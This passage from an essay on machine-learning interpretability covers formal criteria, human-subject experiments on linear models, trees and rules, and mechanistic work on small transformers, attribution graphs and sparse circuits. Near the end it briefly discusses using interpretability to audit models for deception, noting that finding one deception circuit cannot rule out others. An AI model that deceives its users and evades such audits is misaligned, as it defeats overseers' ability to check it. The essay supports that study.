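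For f(c) = c², the left-hand side is c² + δ², so the square fails. The loan formula passes, and it also meets the other two conditions if the analyst and the bank mean the same thing by a late payment. A sum of 10,000 terms would pass too. Barbiero and colleagues recognise that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand parts, and they give a separate property for functions that ignore some of the concepts. But the equations don't specify how many concepts are too many, so somebody still has to decide.

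The second condition, which is the most distinctive, excludes a model that uses the background of a photograph to recognise an apple if the user's concepts describe only the fruit. It does not restrict how the model arrives at its concepts. A deep network could calculate "roundness" from the pixels in a way that nobody can follow, and the model would still meet the condition as long as the number rose and fell with the user's judgement. In that respect the standard is weaker than the 2017 definition, which starts from the inputs.

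One advantage of these conditions is that researchers can measure violations of them. In one test, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and checked whether three models trained on images and text ranked them correctly. All three deviated substantially from the true order. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the researchers swapped the positions of the same two pictures. Moondream2's internal representation did contain the correct order, since the researchers recovered it perfectly by matching each picture to the nearest of a series of sorted examples.

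They also applied the second condition to written reasoning, treating the text as the set of concepts. The language model Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (no violation) to 1. They infer that the information behind each new word is largely independent of the written reasoning. This seems to conflict with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that replacing the reasoning with dots often changed the answer. The two tests may measure different things, because the score compares the effects of very small changes to the model's internal numbers, whereas the dots remove a whole text.

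Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, did better. The violation fell below 0.1 when the researchers kept only the 500 or so most active of its roughly 33,000 supervised concepts. They left the model's 101,000 unsupervised concepts out of the calculation, and they concede that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect or combine. When they switched off all but 16, the output depended on those alone, but the model's predictions got worse.

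The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The evidence comes from small language models, trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. One that predicted each word from the concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a second component, which can use whatever the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. In its simplest form, the combined model is

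f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z),

where F is the part that the user can follow and r is the rest. Barbiero and colleagues show how to train the two so that r doesn't interfere with F, which means that a user can switch r off and recover the model she would have had without it.

That is a useful property, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. A change to the input that leaves every concept unchanged can still change r(z) and therefore the output, which their second condition forbids. With r switched off, the user can follow the model from its concepts onwards, but it predicts text badly. Good predictions depend on r, the part she can't follow.

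## Experiments on whether people understand models they can see in full

A mathematical definition can list the questions users should be able to answer using a model, but finding out whether people answer them correctly requires an experiment. Researchers have run such experiments by showing people small models with every number visible and giving them tasks.

### How to measure understanding

The most common task is to predict the model's output for a given case, such as one applicant's loan score. A correct answer is evidence that a person understands how the model maps that input to an output, as long as she reached it through the calculation. In what-if questions, researchers change one input and ask what happens to the output. These questions are closer to "study" in the definition, because the person has to work out something that isn't written in the model. Researchers can give the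 same questions to people who see the model and people who don't, then compare their answers to measure the effect of seeing it.

Some experiments also test whether seeing a model helps people notice its mistakes. The definition doesn't require this, since an analyst can understand every step of the loan formula without knowing enough about borrowers to spot its errors. But catching mistakes like the one in the pneumonia model is a main reason for wanting interpretable models. How closely people follow a model's predictions is weaker evidence of understanding, since they may follow a model they don't understand or reject one they do.

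### Pricing apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a linear model. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The simpler version of the model was

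price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for every ordinary apartment in the test.

The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups: 248 saw the two-input model with its weights, 247 saw the eight-input model with its weights, 247 had the two-input model with its weights hidden, 256 had the eight-input model with its weights hidden, and 252 had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After ten practice apartments, people with a model judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

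People who saw the two-input model's weights predicted its output much better than the other groups given a model, by about 0.9 standard deviations judging by the published test statistic. People who saw all the weights of the eight-input model did worst, somewhat worse even than those who saw no weights.

In the comparison that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had planned, which used the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model in full followed its predictions about as closely as people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights followed theirs. The small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.5, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large half the time). The researchers had chosen the sample size to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one. People with a model made better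 estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

This comparison changes both the number of inputs and the visibility of the weights. The paper's appendix separates the two effects. In the first experiment, people deviated more from the predictions of visible models than from those of hidden ones (p = 0.016). In the third, where people made their own estimates first, the test statistics imply the opposite, with people moving further towards the model's prediction when they could see the weights (p = 0.001). A more accurate summary is that visibility had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the models.

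### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-input model priced at

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

People without a model gave the apartment a lower price. Those with a model tended to stay closer to the model's price, and those who could see its weights corrected that price less than those who could not (p = 0.003). Based on the published sums of squares, the average gap between the visible and hidden conditions was about $37,000, or about 2 per cent of the model's price. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing the model helped people catch mistakes. The apartment was never sold, so its true price is unknown.

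The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. People who saw the model's weights and people who didn't did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but the paper reports that those who saw the weights ended up significantly further from the sale price. These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the two prices gets closer to one as it gets further from the other, so the result for the three-bathroom apartment is stronger evidence.

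The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people. It recruited 750 new participants, 598 of them with a model in groups of about 150, and divided the prices by ten. People who saw the two-input model's weights again predicted its output best, and again they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model (p = 0.63). The effect on the three-bathroom apartment also returned:

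| Experiment | People analysed | What was different | Effect of visible weights on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 999 | People priced every apartment before they saw a model | No significant effect (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
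| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No significant effect (p = 0.996) |

### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen keep people from noticing what is odd about the apartment. The second is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own final estimate. Those who saw the two weights could work out that the model's price would be high, so their guess may have raised their estimate. Those who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout and guessed lower.

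The fourth experiment removed this source of anchoring by not asking participants to guess the model's prediction. All 800 participants were new and used the two-input model. Half saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights still made smaller corrections than people who didn't, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment.

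The message's effect was less clear for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Visible weights significantly reduced corrections without the message (p < 0.001) but not with it (p = 0.10). A rough calculation from the two test statistics suggests that the difference between these results could be due to chance.

Overload plausibly explains the results for ordinary apartments, where the people who saw eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. It explains the results for unusual apartments less well. The fourth experiment showed people only two weights and a constant, which is not much to take in. In the earlier experiments, eight weights should have overloaded people more than two, but the number of inputs had no strong effect on how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The red message freed up attention,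 but it also hinted that the price might be wrong.

People may instead have come to believe the weights. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each new apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two-input model's weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights and were using them. Someone who believes that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will not be surprised by a high price for an apartment with three. If so, people understood the model well enough to repeat its mistake. This would also explain why the effect disappeared when people had priced all the apartments before seeing any weights.

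No experiment has separated persuasion from overload here, but they call for different remedies. A bank could reduce overload by hiding the weights until an analyst asks for them. If persuasion is the problem, having the analyst first record her own judgement of each applicant would help more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose both measures, along with software that flags unusual cases.

### Tables, trees and rules

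The apartment experiments used only linear models. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared four other ways to present a classifier: decision tables, binary trees, plain if-then rules, and rules whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum. People answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables, which they also found easiest to use. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the decision for each. The billion-row table is an extreme example of this form, so the advantage evidently depends on the table being short.

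In other studies, people did better with other forms. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites one on investment strategies in which trees supported decisions better than tables, and another in which structured if-then-else text worked better than both when people had to identify specific conditions. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from independent rules than from a list in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. The CORELS model of reoffending is such a list, but with only three rules it may be too short for the difference to matter.

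Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks. They hired 1,000 people with at least a high-school education and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a test of basic addition and said they had tried to answer correctly. The inputs were named with letters so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. For the regression and the network, people worked through every multiplication and addition on a worksheet. Participants then had to say what the output would be if one input changed, and they could see their earlier calculation but had no blanks for redoing it. Every answer was yes or no, so random guessing would be right half the time.

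| Model | Correct prediction | Correct what-if answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that people can interpret individual outputs of trees and logistic regressions but not of neural networks, because people answered what-if questions better than chance for all the models except the networks. Beating chance is a low standard, since people can score well above it when most of them are guessing. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, the 64 per cent score for logistic regression means that 27 per cent worked it out and half of the rest guessed correctly. So few worked it out even though they had a worksheet showing what to multiply, and even though logistic regression belongs to a class of models that Doran and colleagues list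 as interpretable.

### How size and complexity matter

Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations that a computer performs for each prediction. In their example, a path with five tests in a tree took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32. People became slower as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. For trees, they also became less accurate, so a single path through a deep tree may be simple in principle and still cause many mistakes. The other two models showed no clear trend in accuracy, perhaps because their counts varied less. The evidence that people struggle above 100 operations is weak, since only the networks were that large.

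Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, kept the form of the model fixed and varied its complexity. They showed people sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. People had to predict a suitable recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one observation would make a difference. Correct answers took about one second longer for each extra line in the rules and about six seconds longer for each newly defined concept. People were slower when a concept was named and defined separately than when it was spelled out wherever it occurred, even though naming it shortened the rules.

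None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. This seems to conflict with the result for trees, but the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules may have slowed them down instead of causing more mistakes. The researchers also kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions and stayed under a time limit, so the results describe people who had already shown they could read such rules. Even they found what-if questions harder. In the experiments on the length of the rules, the odds of a correct what-if answer were at most a quarter of the odds of a correct prediction.

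Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to predict how well people would understand a formula. They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, whom they found through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Some questions asked for an output. For example, people had to estimate (5x₁ + 1) ÷ cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is about −41. Others asked about behaviour over a range, such as whether the output stays within bounds as one input varies. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted

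interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4a − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the number of symbols in the formula and n is the number of operations. Of these operations, a is the number beyond the four of basic arithmetic, such as sines and powers, and c is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another. Adding a fourth weighted input to the loan formula would subtract 1.8 points, because it adds four symbols, two of them operations. Taking the sine of the score would subtract 4.1 points.

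The fitted formula accounts for only about half of the variation, and people can be confident without understanding a model. But the result matches the rule experiments, in which some kinds of complexity burdened people much more than length did. Piltaver (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, also warned that judging comprehensibility by size alone could lead to models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

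### What these tasks can't show

Most participants were new to the model and spent a few minutes on it for a few dollars. A credit analyst who uses one formula every day for a year might do far better with a model that has eight weights. The online workers' poor results show that seeing a model is not enough to understand it. But a model they struggled with could still meet the definition, which is about what a user can understand and, in its 2018 wording, allows for any expertise the user needs.

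Predicting a model's outputs is also a doubtful measure of understanding. In the apartment study, people who saw none of the eight-input model's weights predicted its outputs better than people who saw all eight, presumably because they learned from examples. But only the people who saw the weights had the information to say that one more bathroom adds exactly $350,000 to the predicted price. If the researchers had asked about this, that group would probably have outperformed the other.

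In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted the decisions of a simulated AI that classified curves by the peaks and troughs in one region. They were given an explanation that highlighted part of each curve. Moderately inaccurate highlighting made their predictions worse, but fully correct highlighting did not ensure good predictions. The paper also notes that a participant could predict well by learning which highlighted shapes go with which class, without fully grasping the rule.

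The tasks are also mostly about individual cases rather than whole models. Virgolin and colleagues' questions about ranges come closest to the general questions that readers of the billion-row table couldn't answer. None of the experiments asked people to find an input that never matters, or to list the applicants whom a model would wrongly approve. The experiments test much less than the definition requires, so high scores are weaker evidence that people understand a model, and low scores on such simple tasks are more worrying.

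### Calling a class of models interpretable

Researchers still classify models as interpretable by their form. Billa and colleagues limit the depth of decision trees to make them simulatable, and they count linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight directly indicate an input's contribution. The apartment results don't contradict this judgement about linear models, which concerns a model's parts and not the prediction of its output. But they show that readable parts may not help a particular group of users predict the output, since people who saw eight weights did worse at this than people who saw none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes interpretable models such as linear regression as open to detailed understanding "without additional tools". It uses such a model to test whether transparency makes people less reluctant to rely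 on algorithms, but willingness to use a model is not evidence of understanding it.

The researchers who ran the apartment study were also users of the model. They could see from the $350,000 weight that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this flaw. They say the flaw would have been harder to find with a black box. Seeing the formula allowed a few specialists to identify a general fault, but it made hundreds of online workers slightly less likely to correct an instance of it. Neither result follows from the claim that linear models are interpretable. Researchers could predict both from a claim that specifies the user, the task and the time available, and test it with an experiment.

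## Whether a trained neural network can be made interpretable

Doran and colleagues doubted that most users could interpret a deep neural network, because it may learn its own features from the inputs and it transforms them through non-linear steps. Both obstacles appear even in networks with two units.

### Two units

Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with this network, with income again in units of $10,000:

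A = max(0, 2 × income − 3 × late payments)

B = max(0, income + late payments − 5)

score = A − 3B

The effect of a raise from $40,000 to $50,000 now depends on the applicant's record:

| Late payments | Score at $40,000 | Score at $50,000 | Effect of the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −9 | −12 | −3 |

A unit is on when its sum is above zero and off otherwise. An extra $10,000 of income adds two points through A if A is on, and subtracts three points through B if B is on. Only A is on with no late payments, both are on with two, and only B is on with four. But at an income of $10,000, both are off for someone with two late payments, so a raise to $20,000 doesn't change her score.

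With two units, the analyst can write out four weighted sums, one for each combination of on and off. But thirty units in one layer can have over a billion combinations if there are at least thirty inputs, and a deep network feeds the results into further layers. The complexity results for networks suggest that no general shortcut exists.

Another problem with learned features is that a unit may respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a home owner switches on unit 1, a student switches on unit 2, and an applicant with a guarantor switches on both. A later unit that computes max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) then detects the guarantor, and one that computes max(0, unit 1 − unit 2) detects the home owner. Two units can represent three facts this way as long as few applicants combine them, because a student who owns a home switches on the same units as someone with a guarantor. An analyst who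 tried to interpret unit 1 by itself would find that it responds to both home owners and people with guarantors.

Units in language models respond to mixtures of concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, as a likely reason. Such models don't meet Lipton's standard of decomposability, which requires every part to have a meaning of its own.

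Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to overcome both obstacles by recovering the algorithm a trained network runs. Unlike saliency maps or written reasoning, their results are supposed to describe the calculation itself.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best example of a trained neural network made interpretable is probably the small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. It turns each token into a list of numbers, moves information between positions in a step called attention, and passes the result through layers of units like those described above. It then produces a score for every possible output token.

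This network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as a clock does with hours. It has a single layer with 512 units, and its published dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right as well. Anyone who knows the task can therefore predict the output, and a table of the answers would be far smaller than the network. However, it was not known how the parameters produced those answers.

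The recovered algorithm treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. Then:

1. Turn *a* into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for *b*.
2. Combine the two points into one for the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching rule for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
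4. Do this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, add up the five cosines, and choose the *c* with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when *c* is the right answer. For example, the right answer for 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. For *c* = 37, all five cosines are 1 and the total is 5. For *c* = 45, the cosine with k = 14 is 0.998, so 45 and 37 would be hard to distinguish using that circle alone. The other four cosines bring the total for 45 down to about 1.4, if all five count equally.

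Several kinds of evidence support this account. The numbers that encode the inputs contain only six sizeable frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. A sine and a cosine for each of these five reproduce the parameters that convert the units' activity into scores, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. In the ten corresponding directions, the sine or cosine of w(a + b) accounts for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the units' combined activity.

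Nanda and colleagues then altered the network to test this account. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, the error rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, but deleting everything else from the scores reduced the error by 70 per cent. The algorithm is therefore a slightly simplified version of what the network does. When they removed the ten directions from the units' activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

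The network memorised its training pairs long before it could add unfamiliar ones, and its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs then rose abruptly. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them during training. They found that the algorithm had formed gradually, well before the rise in accuracy.

### The gap in the middle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that the account still contained a black box. It described the inputs and outputs of the 512 units, but not how the units turn one into the other. The only complete description of that step was a list of its outputs for every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues count such a list as no understanding of the step, as the example of the billion-row table also suggested.

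They opened the box for a related kind of network, which adds modulo 59 by an algorithm known as "pizza". It averages the points for *a* and *b*, which gives a point at half the angle of the sum, and the units then have to double that angle. Yip and colleagues found that each unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the integral

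∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn, where φ is an angle that differs from unit to unit and w now uses 59 instead of 113. The formula requires the angle in a unit's outgoing parameters to be twice the angle in its incoming ones. In the trained network this held almost exactly, and the angles were spread roughly evenly around the circle. The results carried over to another 150 networks.

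Two networks can thus learn to add by different methods, which can be hard to tell apart. The pizza method gives a weak signal when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, and this should show in the scores. But the scores of networks thought to use this method looked more like those of Nanda and colleagues' network. Yip and colleagues traced this to extra waves, at twice each main frequency, which make up for the weak signal.

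Modular addition may also be unusually easy to interpret, because mathematicians already knew the identities involved. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that an exact analysis would be difficult for other modular operations, because some have no known formula of this type. Restricting a network's weights to two or three values doesn't necessarily make it easier to interpret either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), such networks learned similar algorithms for addition, but noise made them harder to read.

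### Turning an account into a proof

A convincing explanation of how a network works may still miss something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore tested explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In these networks, attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. With 50, 49, 49 and 49 as inputs, the 50 gets about 53 per cent of the weight, so the network outputs 50 by a narrow margin.

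A proof here consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the parameters, together with an argument that the program never overestimates. The simplest proof just runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences. Others save work by using what the researchers had learned:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
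| Treat the network's three internal paths separately and ignore the order of the numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Using a little knowledge of the structure cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Relying further on the structure cut the computation by another factor of sixteen, but the guaranteed accuracy was much lower, and one variant needing similar computation guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent. The networks themselves were no less accurate. A proof must allow for the worst case in every part left unexplained, and these worst cases add up. If ten unexplained parts each shift a score by one point in a random direction, the total shift is typically about three points, but a proof must allow for ten.

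*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since a faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simple one gives a shorter proof. This test is demanding and doesn't rely on anyone's feeling of having understood. But a guarantee is a single general fact about the network, and a user can accept it without knowing anything about attention. The proof with the best guarantee required no understanding of the network. Checking every possible input was feasible only because the network was tiny. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

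### Attribution graphs

Nobody has an account of a large language model that compares with the one for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead trace how a model produces one token in response to one prompt.

One method begins by training a substitute for the model's layers of units. The substitute has far more parts than the original, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its training keeps almost all of them inactive at any moment. Each part, called a feature, is therefore more likely to stand for a single concept. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best substitute produced the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so the figure might be higher on easy text.

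For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then add the substitute model's remaining errors back in as constants and hold the attention pattern fixed, so that its output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt. In this patched version, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, which the researchers draw as a graph. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph's three main paths run from the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through features for their first letters, to the output.

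An attribution graph describes how a substitute model computes its output for one prompt. To check the graph against the original model, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the discrepancies grow over further layers. The match over short distances makes the graph better evidence than a LIME surrogate.

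Holding attention fixed can also hide how a model chose its answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following a "(b)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that depended on attention.

Arithmetic gave clearer results. For 36 + 59, some of Haiku's features narrow the answer to a rough range, while others work like entries in a table, where final digits of 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. Since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could record each feature's activity on all of them. This exposed many mistakes in the labels they had given the features after looking at ordinary text. For instance, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "a sum ending in 5". They point out that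 such errors must be worse for subjects where nobody can check every case, such as the subtle differences between kinds of refusal.

The graphs are also large. They often contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections even after the researchers discard nine-tenths of the parts, which loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Anthropic's team found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced public software for drawing the graphs on open models, and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs.

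### Transformers with few connections

A different approach is to train a model that is easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to only a few others and is less able to mix concepts.

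The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on twenty small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could still do the task with everything else in the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

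One task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has twelve parts and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head (one of several parallel attention steps) finds the position that the first unit marked and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network.

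Understanding a circuit can let someone predict when a model will fail, as with a circuit for closing lists. The model has to produce one bracket after a simple list and two after a list within a list. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over the whole text, and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold between them works. But two in forty tokens average only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. By predicting the failure from the circuit, they studied how the model maps inputs to outputs, as the definition requires. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on such lists.

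These circuits are part of the model that makes the predictions, which is an advantage over attribution graphs. But each describes only one behaviour, on prompts the researchers constructed. They analysed three circuits in detail, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They could only partly interpret the circuit for the variable-type task.

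Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both interpretability and prediction, but nobody has yet kept such models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights.

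To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. As with attribution graphs, the readable description is of a substitute for the original model, and the evidence that it applies to the original is still preliminary.

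*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Together with the zero weights, which need no explanation, these make up a large part of the network. Of the results here, this comes closest to decomposability. Explaining individual weights doesn't mean that anyone understands the whole network, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

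### Several accounts of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a network has a single correct explanation to recover. They trained a network with six hidden units on the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in different ways, such as "*a* or *b*, and not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

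Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small neural network and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit could be read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings, most of which contradicted one another. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

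Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that having contradictory accounts of a network may not matter if an account lets people predict and control it. That would be enough for someone who only needs correct predictions, but it doesn't meet the 2017 definition, which requires a user to understand how inputs are mapped to outputs. At most one of two contradictory accounts can be right about that.

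The contradictions are between summaries of the network's calculation, while the calculation itself is not in doubt. A network with two inputs, six hidden units and one output has about 25 parameters, and an analyst could write out its calculation as she did for the two-unit loan network, without mentioning logical steps. The contradictions remain a problem for large networks, because a person can hold only a summary of their calculations in mind.

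Stricter tests may rule out some of the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues say that choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, but they see promise in requiring an explanation to cover the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit. The work on modular addition partly did this by showing that deleting the ten directions ruined the network's performance, while deleting the other frequencies did not. Training also seems to matter. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer possible explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. It is unknown whether language models, which learn a vast number of tasks, have even fewer.

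### What partial accounts leave out

Most of what a language model does remains unexplained even where these methods work. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Haiku for malicious software in scrambled capitals and the model refuses. For the scrambled words, the graph is almost entirely error, meaning activity the substitute failed to reproduce, so nobody can trace the source of the refusal.

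Better methods might make trained networks more interpretable, or there may be nothing simple to find. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the field makes sense because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. They think it can succeed only if their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is true. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. Such models would resemble the random tables that have no summary. Other critics doubt the whole enterprise, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in their 2025 commentary *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites this commentary but continues the research.

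Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by "seeking to understand less". They would train a sparse substitute only on a narrow, important set of cases, such as those involving deception or refusal, and use it to help argue that a model is safe.

This could be well worth doing, because the failure on long lists shows that understanding one circuit can reveal a fault that ordinary tests might miss. But safety often depends on a claim about the whole mapping, for example that a model never deceives its users. Someone who understands one circuit for deception still can't rule out another in an unexamined part of the network.

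### Who sees, studies and understands

The table gives a judgement of each result under the 2017 definition:

| Result | What it describes | Seeing | Studying | Understanding | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
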